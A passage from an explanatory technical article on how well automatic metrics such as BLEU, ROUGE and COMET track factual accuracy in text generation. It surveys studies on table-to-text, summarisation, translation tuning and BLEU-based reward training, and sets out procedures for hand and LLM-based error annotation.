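*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) found a similar conflict in a large language model. The researchers tested five models on 500 examples from ToTTo. The strongest was LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights and fills in the gaps of a masked text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers put between zero and ten worked examples in the prompt, each a table with its reference sentence. They also tested a version of LLaDA that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on 5,000 such pairs.

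They measured accuracy with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Here it estimated the probability that the table supports the generated sentence.

| Examples in the prompt | BLEU, original | Entailment, original | BLEU, fine-tuned | Entailment, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 0.781 | 12.09 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 21.54 | 0.623 | 24.15 | 0.355 |
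| 3 | 21.83 | 0.615 | 23.28 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 21.96 | 0.516 | 23.91 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 20.73 | 0.565 | 21.99 | 0.552 |

Of these ten configurations, the one with the highest BLEU has the lowest entailment, and the correlation between the two scores is −0.86. Across the five models, each at its best BLEU, the correlation is 0.74, because the three weaker models scored low on both. BLEU was therefore useful for identifying the better models but poor for choosing the best configuration of LLaDA, much as it was for the invented systems with three settings each.

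Much of the negative correlation comes from the difference between giving a model no examples and giving it one, and this may exaggerate the problem. Without an example of the references' style, a model gets a lower BLEU score for harmless reasons. It may also stay close to the table's wording, which makes its output easy for an entailment model to classify as supported. Without the two zero-example configurations, the correlation is −0.71, and a large part of that comes from the fine-tuned model with one example.

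Merimi and colleagues also checked 30 outputs per model by hand, all generated with three examples in the prompt. They judged 47% of the original model's outputs faithful, against 27% of the fine-tuned model's. With only 30 outputs per model, this gap could be chance. The fine-tuned model's advantage in BLEU is also uncertain, because a sentence-by-sentence test found no significant difference. However, the loss in entailment with one example in the prompt was highly significant.

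Some of the mistakes seem to result from reference divergence. One input gives the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn, but no performer. The reference names the actress Alma Jodorowsky. The original LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams played the role, and the fine-tuned version named Colin Hanks. If the worked examples also name performers who are missing from their tables, the model learns from them to supply a name.

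Choosing a model by how well it predicts held-out text, instead of by BLEU, can also favor one that makes more factual mistakes. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning with a method that limits how much a model can learn from any single example. The privately trained models often had lower perplexity (a measure based on average training loss, where lower is better), but the Wikipedia-style articles they wrote were less accurate on average. The paper compared two training methods, so it doesn't show that perplexity would mislead a developer tuning only one of them.

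### Correlations with human ratings

In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), Reiter and Belz had 14 experts rate weather forecasts for clarity and accuracy, then calculated how well BLEU scores agreed with the ratings. Six kinds of forecast came from computer systems and one was written by people. BLEU had a correlation of 0.58 with clarity and −0.28 with accuracy.

These figures match the idea that BLEU rewards fluency, but with only seven data points, the true correlation with accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.60. As on RotoWire, the sign also depends on which systems are included. It is negative here because of two systems that chose their own content from the weather data. Experts rated them the most accurate, but they came fifth and seventh in BLEU. Among the other five kinds of forecast, which all conveyed the same content, the correlation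 between BLEU and accuracy was 0.50.

Novikova and colleagues compared two systems on each of three datasets. Each time, the system with the higher overlap scores also had the higher average rating for informativeness, and in two of the three cases it had a slightly lower rating for grammar and fluency. This is some evidence that overlap scores don't mainly reward fluency, but the differences were mostly small, and the informativeness ratings reflect coverage, not accuracy.

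Overlap scores also matched human ratings more closely for bad texts than for good ones. Their correlation with the ratings was 0.3 to 0.5 among texts that people had rated very uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 among average and good texts. Very low ratings made up at most 7% of the data. A developer can probably trust BLEU to rule out settings that produce nonsense, but has much less reason to trust it when choosing among the rest.

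Two groups directly measured how well metric scores for summaries agree with factual consistency. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) asked annotators whether sentences from automatic summaries were faithful to the article. The correlation between faithfulness and ROUGE-1 was 0.15 on a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.05 on XSum, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The same annotations show that fluency and accuracy don't have to conflict. The summariser BERTSUM had the best ratings for fluency and accuracy on both datasets. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, on average 98% of annotators found its sentences meaningful and 95% found them faithful, compared with 93% and 70% for the next best system.

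Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) collected a larger set of judgments for *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. Three annotators checked every sentence of 2,250 summaries and marked the type of each error. After controlling for differences between systems and between datasets, the researchers found partial correlations with factual consistency of 0.10 for BLEU and 0.14 for ROUGE-1. Both are small, though very unlikely to be zero.

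Pagnoni and colleagues also tested which errors the scores detect by leaving out one type at a time. ROUGE was best at detecting content that did not come from the article. It agreed better with the annotators when errors such as a wrong person, action, place or time were left out. This fits the Luttinen sentence, where a wrong name broke up only a few matches.

### Why a weak positive correlation doesn't rule out harm

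A correlation of 0.10 or 0.14 means that higher-scoring summaries are slightly more accurate. But these correlations are calculated across individual texts, whereas a developer chooses between models, so selecting a model by BLEU or ROUGE could still lead to more mistakes.

Let $S$ be the score of a single text, $A$ its accuracy and $m$ the model that wrote it. The covariance over all texts from all models then splits into two parts:

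$$\text{Cov}(S, A) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Cov}(S, A \mid m)\big]}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\text{Cov}\big(\bar{S}_m, \bar{A}_m\big)}_{\text{between models}}$$

Here $\bar{S}_m$ and $\bar{A}_m$ are the averages for model $m$. The within-model part is positive if a model's higher-scoring texts tend to be its more accurate ones. This is likely, because some inputs are easier than others. For example, a routine goal with one scorer and no assist is easy to describe correctly, and the journalist probably described it in a standard phrase that the network also uses.

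Only the between-model part matters for model selection. Every candidate writes about the same validation records, so easy and hard records affect all of them, and the developer compares only their average scores. BLEU is not exactly an average over sentences, but the same reasoning applies.

Suppose two settings of a hockey generator each describe 500 easy and 500 hard events:

| | Easy events | Hard events | All events |
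|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | Score 0.60, 96% accurate | Score 0.30, 84% accurate | Score 0.45, 90% accurate |
| Setting B | Score 0.64, 93% accurate | Score 0.34, 79% accurate | Score 0.49, 86% accurate |

Within each setting, sentences with higher scores are more accurate. Over all 2,000 sentences, the correlation between score and accuracy is 0.19, slightly higher than the correlations for BLEU and ROUGE in the summary studies. But the developer who selects by score keeps setting B and loses four percentage points of accuracy. The within-model part is 0.00975 and the between-model part is −0.0004, which is too small to show in the overall correlation but alone determines how the developer's choice affects accuracy.

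The partial correlations from FRANK hold the system constant, so they describe only the within-model part and omit the between-model part, which is the one that matters for selection. In principle, one could estimate the between-model part from the annotations, but the 2,250 summaries come from only nine combinations of system and dataset, so the estimate would rest on nine data points. Those systems also differ in their basic design rather than in their settings.

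## What happens in translation and when BLEU itself is the training signal?

Translation researchers have tuned to BLEU for longer than anyone else. From 2003 until neural networks took over about a decade later, developers usually finished a translation system by setting its weights to the values that gave the highest BLEU. If tuning to BLEU generally makes text less accurate, the damage should be visible in translation. More recently, researchers have also trained language models with BLEU as the reward, which optimizes for BLEU much more strongly than choosing among finished models does.

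### Minimum error rate training

The translation systems of the 2000s built sentences out of phrase pairs from earlier translations. For a source sentence $f$, the system scored each candidate translation $e$ with a weighted sum of features:

$$\text{score}(e) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lambda_m h_m(e, f)$$

One feature measured how often the chosen phrases were translations of each other in the training texts. Another came from a language model, which estimated how likely a sentence was in the target language, regardless of the source sentence. Others covered length and word order. A typical system had about fifteen features and output the candidate with the highest total score.

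The developer has to set the weights $\lambda_m$. Gradients don't help, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every chosen translation the same, and therefore BLEU too. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a search that avoids this problem:

1. The system translates a tuning set with some initial weights and keeps a list of the best candidates for each sentence, often 100.
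2. The search program varies one weight and holds the others fixed. Each candidate's score is then a straight line.
3. It finds the points where one candidate's line overtakes another's at the top. The system's output changes only at these points.
4. It computes BLEU over the whole tuning set for each interval between them and moves the weight to the best interval.
5. It does the same for the other weights until BLEU stops rising, then tries again from random starting points, because the search can get stuck.
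6. The system translates the tuning set again with the new weights and adds the new candidates to the lists. The search continues until the lists stop growing.

Suppose a source sentence says that a minister will not attend a meeting. One candidate translation is clumsy but correct, and scores −5 on the language model and −2 on the system's other features combined. A smoother candidate omits "not" and scores −3 and −4, respectively. If the language model has weight $\lambda$, the totals are $-2-5\lambda$ and $-4-3\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 1$. The system produces the correct sentence when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the smoother one when it is above 1. Tuning chooses whichever side of 1 gives the higher BLEU over the whole tuning set, so it can favor fluency over accuracy without anyone intending it. All the candidate weights belong to one system, which makes this closer to the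 hockey case than a comparison of different designs.

### Tuning the same system to other scores

Lo, Addanki and colleagues (2013), in *Improving machine translation by training against an automatic semantic frame based evaluation*, tested whether a score based on meaning would be a better target. They tuned three versions of one Chinese–English system. The first maximised BLEU. The second minimised TER, the number of edits needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the reference's length. The third maximised MEANT, which automatically identifies who did what to whom in the output and the reference and measures how well the two match.

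Two evaluators then ranked the three translations of 150 news sentences and 150 web forum sentences by adequacy, which is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source. The table shows how many sentences each version won outright:

| Tuned to | News, evaluator 1 | News, evaluator 2 | Forum, evaluator 1 | Forum, evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 37 | 42 | 47 | 42 |
| TER | 22 | 24 | 28 | 23 |
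| MEANT | 55 | 56 | 59 | 68 |

The MEANT version won more often in every column, although its BLEU on the news test set was lower (25.9 against 29.9). In one sentence about Hamas militants attacking Gaza, the BLEU version turned both main verbs into nouns, while the MEANT version kept them as verbs with the right subjects.

The advantage on news is uncertain. Including ties, the first evaluator ranked the MEANT-tuned version first 77 times and the BLEU-tuned version 69 times, and Lo and colleagues report only 80% confidence in the difference, compared with 95% for the forum sentences. The number of candidates also changed along with the tuning target. Because MEANT is slow to compute, they used lists of 10 candidates for it and 100 for the other scores. On the news test set, the two versions had almost the same MEANT score, 0.1676 and 0.1667, so better MEANT scores may not explain the evaluators'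 preference.

In an earlier experiment, tuning to scores other than BLEU never produced translations that people significantly preferred to BLEU-tuned ones. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, tuned a Chinese–English and an Arabic–English system to more than a dozen scores. For 200 sentences per language, crowdworkers compared pairs of translations and picked the one that was "easiest to read and best conveys what is stated in the reference". For Chinese, they preferred BLEU-tuned translations to those tuned to an extended version of TER in 57.5% of cases. For Arabic, they preferred BLEU-tuned translations to those tuned to one version of METEOR, a score that also accepts synonyms, in 62% of cases.

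This was surprising, because TER and METEOR had agreed better than BLEU with human ratings of finished systems. As Cer and colleagues point out, Och had assumed that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality". Tuning can exploit weaknesses that don't matter much when people compare systems. The standard version of METEOR gives much more weight to covering the reference's words than to avoiding extra ones, so it favours long translations. The Chinese system tuned to it needed about 85 edits per 100 reference words, compared with 77 for the BLEU-tuned one. When the researchers gave equal weight to covering the reference's words and avoiding extra ones, the figure fell to 75.

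Lo's evaluators, who judged only accuracy, rated translations from systems tuned to BLEU below those from systems tuned to MEANT. Cer's crowdworkers judged readability and meaning together, and rated BLEU-tuned translations at least as highly as those tuned to other metrics. These results are consistent with BLEU tuning producing fluent but somewhat less accurate text. But Cer and colleagues didn't test MEANT or any other metric that analyses who did what to whom, so BLEU may simply be a better tuning target than the other overlap metrics and a worse one than MEANT in every respect.

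### Why translation may suffer less

Translators who write references, unlike the hockey journalists, are supposed to include everything the source says and add nothing. Reference divergence is therefore much rarer in translation, so a system has less to gain from guessing details that are missing from its input. It also doesn't lose matches for reporting different events from the reference. Some translation test sets have several references per sentence, such as the four in Lo's news data.

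BLEU still deducts little for a wrong name or a missing "not". In his 2018 post about the Cotto coffee shop, Reiter was therefore puzzled that BLEU predicts human ratings fairly well in translation but poorly in other kinds of text generation. He supposed that either neural translation systems don't invent things or the people who rate their output don't much mind, and he found both possibilities surprising.

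A reader living in Denmark replied that Google's translations constantly changed prices in Danish kroner to Swedish or Norwegian currency. Another suggested that the difference between average and worst-case quality might be the answer, and Reiter agreed it was a good point. If a wrong currency lowers the BLEU score of one sentence in 200 by a quarter, a system with a score of 40 loses about 0.05 points. If human ratings are also averages over many sentences, they will barely change either, so BLEU and the ratings will agree even though neither reflects the mistake. This explanation is plausible, but it means that good agreement in translation is weak evidence that BLEU detects rare, serious errors.

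### The trade-off between accuracy and naturalness

The hockey team's problem involved a conflict between fluent and correct text. In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) argue that some such conflict is almost unavoidable in translation. They define accuracy as how close a system's translations are, on average, to the reference or the source, using any chosen score. Naturalness describes the system's output as a whole, and is highest when nobody could tell a large collection of its translations from texts originally written in the target language.

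A system that ignores its input and prints random newspaper sentences produces perfectly natural text that is useless as a translation. A perfectly accurate system would produce perfectly natural text only if its translations happened to have exactly the same distribution as native texts. The German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" shows why this is unlikely. The translation "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd.

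Flamich and colleagues then consider the best accuracy that any system $Q$ can reach with a naturalness of at least $N$:

$$A(N) = \max_{Q}\ \text{accuracy}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{naturalness}(Q) \ge N$$

They prove that $A(N)$ never rises as $N$ increases, which follows almost directly from the definition because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. For suitable measures of naturalness, they also prove that the curve is concave, so each further gain in one quality requires giving up more of the other. The more important step is the argument that the most accurate system won't also be perfectly natural. This argument assumes that naturalness in English doesn't depend on the source language, which is a reasonable choice but not the only possible one.

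The theorem limits only systems that are already close to the curve. A poor system can improve in both accuracy and fluency, and human ratings from a 2024 translation contest show this pattern. The two rose together among the weaker systems but tended to move in opposite directions among the best ones, most clearly from English to German and from Japanese to Chinese. The company Unbabel had apparently optimised its entry for COMET, a neural score with its own weaknesses. The entry had the best automatic scores, but human raters judged other systems better. Its accuracy was high, but its fluency had suffered.

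The change of direction among the best systems resembles an extremal Goodhart effect, but the paper's conclusion about BLEU is the opposite of what the Turku team saw. Flamich and colleagues expect a system that overfits to BLEU to become less natural, partly because they treat any score that compares a translation with a reference as a measure of accuracy. By that definition, the sentence that wrongly credited Luttinen's goal to Sailio was highly accurate. Human judgments are needed to check whether BLEU tracks meaning more closely than fluency.

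### Which scores favour accuracy?

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, made this check on five datasets from translation contests in 2023 and 2024. Professional annotators had marked the errors in each translation, and the researchers added up the penalties for adequacy and fluency errors separately. In 26% to 33% of the pairs of systems, depending on the dataset, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent. The researchers then counted how often each automatic score ranked the more adequate one higher:

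| Score | Real systems | Balanced set of invented systems |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL (a large COMET variant without references) | 78% | 73% |
| BLEU, averaged over sentences | 71% | 59% |
| chrF | 71% | 65% |
| COMET | 67% | 73% |
| MetricX (a neural score from Google) | 64% | 70% |
| Probability under the language model Gemma | 38% | 47% |

Only the language model, which doesn't compare the translation with anything, favoured the more fluent system. This is the best direct evidence against the idea that BLEU mainly rewards fluency. But BLEU was unreliable even when one system was better in both respects, ranking that system higher only 74% of the time, compared with 94% for MetricX.

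Shayegh and colleagues also estimated how much each score changes with one kind of error while the other stays the same. These estimates correspond to the weights $w_A$ and $w_F$ in the earlier model of BLEU as a weighted sum. One penalty point changed BLEU by 1.20 for adequacy and by 0.76 for fluency, a ratio of 1.6. The variance among systems was also three times as large for adequacy on average, so the ratio of the standard deviations was about 1.7. Choosing by BLEU would then tend to lower adequacy only if the correlation between adequacy and fluency were below −1.6 × 1.7, or about −2.7. A correlation cannot be below −1, so BLEU should have been a safe guide to adequacy among these systems, however strong the trade-off.

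The calculation is rough because the weights come from single sentences. It also describes systems built by different teams. If adequacy varied only a third as much as fluency among the settings of one system, the threshold would be about −0.5, and choosing by BLEU could do harm. Adequacy is broader than factual accuracy. A translation that omits a clause loses adequacy and many n-grams, so part of BLEU's good result may come from detecting omissions rather than false statements.

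The choice of systems can also bias the results. If the systems in a contest differ mostly in adequacy, a score that follows adequacy will seem to agree best with the overall human ranking. Shayegh and colleagues tried to remove this bias by inventing systems. For each source sentence, they sorted the real translations by adequacy and assigned the best one to the first invented system, the next best to the second, and so on. They then did the same for fluency. BLEU's preference for adequacy fell to 59% in this set.

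*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, September 2026) found that such invented systems are unrealistic because the quality of their translations varies too little from sentence to sentence. The paper instead weighted the real systems differently, so that differences in adequacy or fluency counted for more. This changed the ranking of several versions of MetricX and a COMET variant on Chinese–English data from 2023, but hardly changed the ranking on English–German data from 2024. The 59% for BLEU is therefore less trustworthy than the 71%, but the 71% applies only to the systems in those contests.

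### BLEU as a reward

Reinforcement learning can adjust billions of weights, while minimum error rate training adjusts about a dozen. The model generates texts, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the texts with high rewards more likely. Earlier attempts to use BLEU as the reward often led to unstable training or worse text. Training this way could produce a much stronger version of the hockey result, because the model could learn to produce stock phrases and plausible guesses directly.

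In contrast, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that web searches supported a larger share of a model's claims after training with BLEU as the reward than after training in two other ways. They cite the Turku paper among several that criticise BLEU for its weak connection with factual accuracy.

They started from three language models with 3 to 8 billion weights that had not yet had their developers' usual training as assistants. The data were 5,000 instructions, mostly writing tasks, each with a reference answer. People had written 45% of the references in the larger pool from which these came, and language models such as ChatGPT the rest. The researchers picked the instructions on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU. For each one, the model wrote eight answers, and a program computed the BLEU $R_k$ of each against the reference. The training signal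 for answer $k$ was its advantage over the rest of the group:

$$\text{advantage}_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage became more likely and the others less likely. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure using rewards from a neural reward model trained on human preferences, and fine-tuned the models directly on the reference answers.

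Before training, the 7-billion-weight model averaged 34.3 on four instruction-following tests judged by another language model. It reached 44.6 with BLEU as the reward, 45.9 with the reward model and 40.0 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reached 45.8 when run for as many steps as the other methods, so BLEU was competitive but not better. Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the other in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

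To measure factual accuracy, Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into separate claims and looks for support for each in web search results. They tested versions of the 7-billion-weight model on three sets of questions. These are the shares of claims that VeriScore found to be supported:

| Questions | Fine-tuned on references | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
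| FreshQA (200 questions) | 57.2% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
| LongFact (100) | 82.6% | 81.6% | 84.9% |
| AskHistorians (100) | 48.4% | 45.0% | 49.4% |

The BLEU-trained model did best on all three sets, though on AskHistorians it beat the fine-tuned model by only one point. It made more claims than the fine-tuned model on every set, so it probably made more unsupported ones too. The researchers' main measure also gives credit for making enough supported claims. By that measure, the BLEU-trained model led on two sets, and on FreshQA it tied with the model trained using the reward model.

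This is a counterexample to the idea that optimising BLEU must make text less accurate than the alternatives. It is weaker evidence that BLEU makes a model more accurate, because the comparison doesn't include the untrained model. All three methods could have lowered accuracy, with BLEU lowering it least. The fine-tuned version tested also seems to be the one trained for less time.

VeriScore itself makes mistakes. When asked how old the world's oldest verified living person was, the BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong birth date, and wrote that she was still alive in October 2023, although she had died in April 2022. It never stated an age. VeriScore marked only 3 of the 19 claims it extracted as unsupported, because the answer also contained safe statements, such as that Tanaka had lived through the Second World War. A model can therefore raise its share of supported claims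 by adding obviously true statements. VeriScore was also inconsistent, marking the claim that Tanaka had lived through the Great Depression as supported in one place and unsupported in another.

The model also gets no record with these questions, so a true detail it adds from memory is not an error, though it would be in a hockey report.

Good references may explain much of the result. If the reference is correct and answers the question, an answer that resembles it is likely to contain the same facts. In one of the paper's examples, two answers give the world's population in 2000. The one with the correct figure, 6.1 billion, had a BLEU of 0.18, and the other, which gave several contradictory figures, had 0.10. Also, the models could already write fluently, so eight answers to the same instruction may have differed more in content than in grammar, which would make BLEU less likely to do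 harm.

Tests on real conversations suggest that BLEU's agreement with human preferences depends on the references. Chang and colleagues checked how often BLEU scored the user's preferred answer higher in about 900 pairs of chatbot answers. It did so in up to about 72% of pairs when the references came from the strongest language models, but in only 60.9% when they came from a very small model. Always picking the longer answer matched users' preferences in 65.1% of pairs. With references from five strong models together, BLEU reached 74.2%, close to the 76.7% of the reward model used in training. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can look very different.

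A capable model doesn't always write good references. In a smaller experiment, Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model on references from different sources. It averaged 45.3 on the four instruction tests with the original references and 42.4 with Claude's. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the top-ranked chatbot of the group, it averaged only 34.6, about the same as with no training. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the training procedure cut the model off at 512, so it often couldn't have matched their length. The researchers measured factual accuracy only for the model trained on the original references, so they didn't test whether poor references would have made its claims less accurate, as poor references did for the summaries and biographies.

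## What can tuning by hand achieve?

The team generating hockey reports gave up its BLEU search and set the hyperparameters by hand. A person checking the game record can see that a sentence names the wrong scorer, even if it closely matches the journalist's wording. But people read slowly and overlook mistakes, and their expectations can influence what they notice. How well tuning by hand works therefore depends on how well the developer organises the reading.

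### A procedure for comparing settings

Most of the following procedure adapts advice on error analysis from van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*:

1. The developer draws a random sample of validation records and generates a text for each one under every setting.
2. A script hides which setting produced which text and shuffles the texts. If two settings produce the same text, readers see it only once.
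3. Readers compare each text with its record and mark the factual errors. They also count the facts, because a setting that writes less has fewer chances to be wrong.
4. Other readers rate fluency without seeing the record, so that a wrong score can't affect their rating.
5. The script reveals the settings, and the developer applies a rule chosen in advance.

The weight given to factual errors can decide which setting wins. Suppose setting A makes a factual error in 10% of its sentences and writes 30% of them clumsily, while setting B makes errors in 15% and writes 10% clumsily. If one factual error counts as much as three clumsy sentences, B is better, with 55 penalty points per 100 sentences to A's 60. If it counts as much as five, A is better, with 80 points to B's 85. A newsroom that checks every report might choose three, while one that publishes reports unread should choose a much higher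 number.

### Marking errors in basketball reports

For marking the errors, the best-documented method comes from Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. Three annotators read each basketball report, highlight every error and assign it to one of six categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect number | Two losses for a team that had none |
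| Incorrect name | "Monday" for a game played on Wednesday |
| Incorrect word | "Out-scored" for a team that trailed in the first half |
| Context error | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" after a sentence about a player on the other team |
| Not checkable | A player's average "on the season so far" |
| Other | A nonsensical phrase |

Some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. If a report credits Lou Williams with another player's 30 points and 6 rebounds, an annotator could mark one wrong name or two wrong numbers. The instructions are to choose the option that marks the fewest errors.

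Thomson and Reiter count a statement as an error if it is false in the real world, even if the input has no information about it, so a lucky guess about a team's next opponent is not an error. They argue that real-world accuracy is what users care about. For tuning, a stricter definition that requires the input to support every statement is probably safer.

They recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Applicants had to find at least 70% of the known errors in a test report. Of the 18 who tried, ten made no effort, four failed and four passed. Three of those who passed did the main work. Each annotator needed about 25 minutes per report. Each report cost about $30 in total and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

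An error normally counted if at least two of the three annotators had marked it. Their agreement on the type of error was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Most disagreements occurred because one annotator had missed an error.

The 21 reports, which came from three neural networks, contained 418 errors, about 20 each. Thomson and Reiter estimate that a usable system would need to average less than one error per report. Wrong numbers made up 44% of the errors and wrong names 25%. In a larger set of 60 reports, described by Thomson and Reiter (2021) in *Generation Challenges*, 290 of the 317 wrong names were teams or days of the week. Many of these wrong names came from sentences about the next game, for which the networks had no data.

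*Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) measured how many errors a single reader misses. In 90 reports, each annotator alone found 82% to 87% of the errors on the final list, and any two together found more than 95%. The true shares are probably lower, because errors that only one annotator noticed usually didn't make the list.

A small sample can also be misleading. In the 2020 study, with seven reports per system, the network from Wiseman's team averaged 20.3 errors per report, and a newer network that plans its content first averaged 20.9. With 30 reports each, the averages were 24.3 and 18.8. The seven reports also covered different games for each system, and Thomson and Reiter warned that this would make a comparison unfair.

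### How much reading is enough?

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of events that two settings describe with a factual error. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, a developer needs to read roughly this many events under each setting:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For error rates of 15% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 events. The hockey system's test reports averaged 8.6 events each, which gives these approximate numbers:

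| Error rates | Events per setting | Hockey reports per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 40% | 50 | 6 |
| 15% and 30% | 120 | 14 |
| 15% and 25% | 250 | 29 |
| 15% and 20% | 900 | 104 |
| 15% and 17% | 5,300 | 610 |

Checking a few dozen reports is therefore enough to identify a setting that is much worse, but not to rank settings that are close. If the hockey team had also checked 510 events from a second system, an observed gap of five points would have been significant, but a true gap of five points would have produced a significant result only 56% of the time. Checking the team's whole validation set, about 213 games, would reliably distinguish only settings that differ by at least about 3.4 points.

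Using the same records for every setting can reduce the number of events the developer has to check. Suppose two settings both fail on the same 10% of events, one fails on another 5%, and the other fails on a different 10%. Their error rates are again 15% and 20%, but a paired test uses only the events where they differ, so checking about 470 events in total is enough. The formula applies to independent events, but a report that confuses the two teams may get several events wrong at once, in which case the developer needs to read more reports.

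When the goal is to rank settings, having one reader check each text may be a better use of time than having three, because the time saved can go into reading more texts. If a reader misses 15% of the errors under every setting, the measured error rates will all be too low, but the settings will still rank in the same order.

### Can the readers be trusted?

Readers may trust a fluent sentence too easily, which would favour the models that BLEU favours. The closest evidence comes from 40 basketball reports by human writers. Thomson and colleagues planted 355 simple errors in them, such as a changed number or a teammate's name, to keep the annotators alert. At least two of the three annotators caught 94% of these. The annotators also found 63 errors by the original writers, not counting statements they couldn't check.

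So fluent text doesn't necessarily make trained readers miss mistakes they are looking for. But the planted errors were easy, and the experiment didn't compare the same errors in fluent and clumsy text. Clumsy text can also make errors hard to mark. One network produced a sentence, about a player who helped give his team "a commanding Game 1 loss", that was so garbled that annotators struggled to mark specific errors. A developer could measure the effect of fluency directly by planting the same wrong names in texts from a fluent and a clumsy setting and comparing how many the readers find in each.

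Developers who know which setting produced a text may also see what they expect in it. Hiding the settings helps, though readers may still recognise one from its output, for example by unusually long sentences. Ideally, the readers have no stake in the result. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that expectations can also make researchers overlook whole kinds of errors, and therefore suggest registering the plan and the expected results before starting.

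Another objection is that nobody can repeat a choice based on one team's impression of good balance. Publishing the instructions, texts and marks largely solves this, because other researchers can recheck the errors and apply a different rule. But researchers used to report errors in detail only rarely. Van Miltenburg's team looked at papers from three text generation conferences held in 2010, 2015 and 2020. Of the 71 that presented a system and could have included an error analysis, only five did.

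Tuning by hand can also overfit to the validation set. If ten settings all have a true error rate of 15%, and someone reads 100 events from each, the setting that looks best will appear to have an error rate of about 9.5% on average, assuming the mistakes are independent. Rereading the same records makes this worse, because the developer starts to adjust the settings until a few familiar mistakes disappear. The remedy is to compare the settings on a fixed sample and then check the best one on records that nobody has read.

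Tuners can read fewer reports if they use an automatic score only to discard bad settings. Checking 900 events for each of thirty settings would mean reading over 3,000 hockey reports, while checking three finalists would mean reading about 310. BLEU is suitable for this because it is better at recognising bad texts than at ranking good ones, but the cutoff has to be low. Among the first four weightings of Rebuffel's biography network, a BLEU cutoff of 35 would have removed only the least precise one. A cutoff of 42 would have left only the setting with the highest BLEU, which was seven points less precise than the most precise setting.

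### Can language models mark the errors?

Language models have made error marking much cheaper. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had six models and a group of screened crowdworkers mark errors in 1,200 generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Marking a thousand texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the better models. The researchers then checked 108 marks from each group and judged 52 of the models' and 49 of the crowdworkers' fully correct.

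The models thus matched people who weren't very reliable themselves. In the basketball study, a later check found that 92% to 98% of each annotator's marks were valid, though the checkers included the annotators. Part of the gap may arise because Kasner and colleagues took equal numbers of marks from each error category, so difficult categories such as "misleading" counted as much as plain contradictions. Results also varied by model, with 12 of 18 marks correct for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and 5 of 18 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

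In Kasner's tests, detailed instructions improved the models' marking of errors, while adding five worked examples helped one model and hurt another. The answer format also matters. Kasner and colleagues had the models list each error with a quotation, which software then located in the text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most consistent method across four tasks was having the model put tags around the relevant words in the text.

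In a test from August 2026, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent had GPT-5.1 and three people mark errors in 240 texts from four systems in five domains, including ice hockey (*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*). The model's results for whole systems correlated with the people's at above 0.90. The people agreed well with each other about incorrect facts (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but poorly about what was misleading or impossible to check. A developer who wants a stable error count should therefore report plain contradictions separately.

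The four systems differed in size or training method, so the high correlation doesn't guarantee that GPT-5.1 can rank similar settings of one system. Song and colleagues also compared versions of one small model, changing only how they prepared the training data. GPT-5.1 checked 100 hockey reports from each of three versions and marked 3, 4 and 12 errors. The difference between 3 and 4 could easily be chance. Distinguishing 0.03 errors per report from 0.06 would take nearly 800 reports per setting, which is a lot for people to read but cheap to check with a language model.

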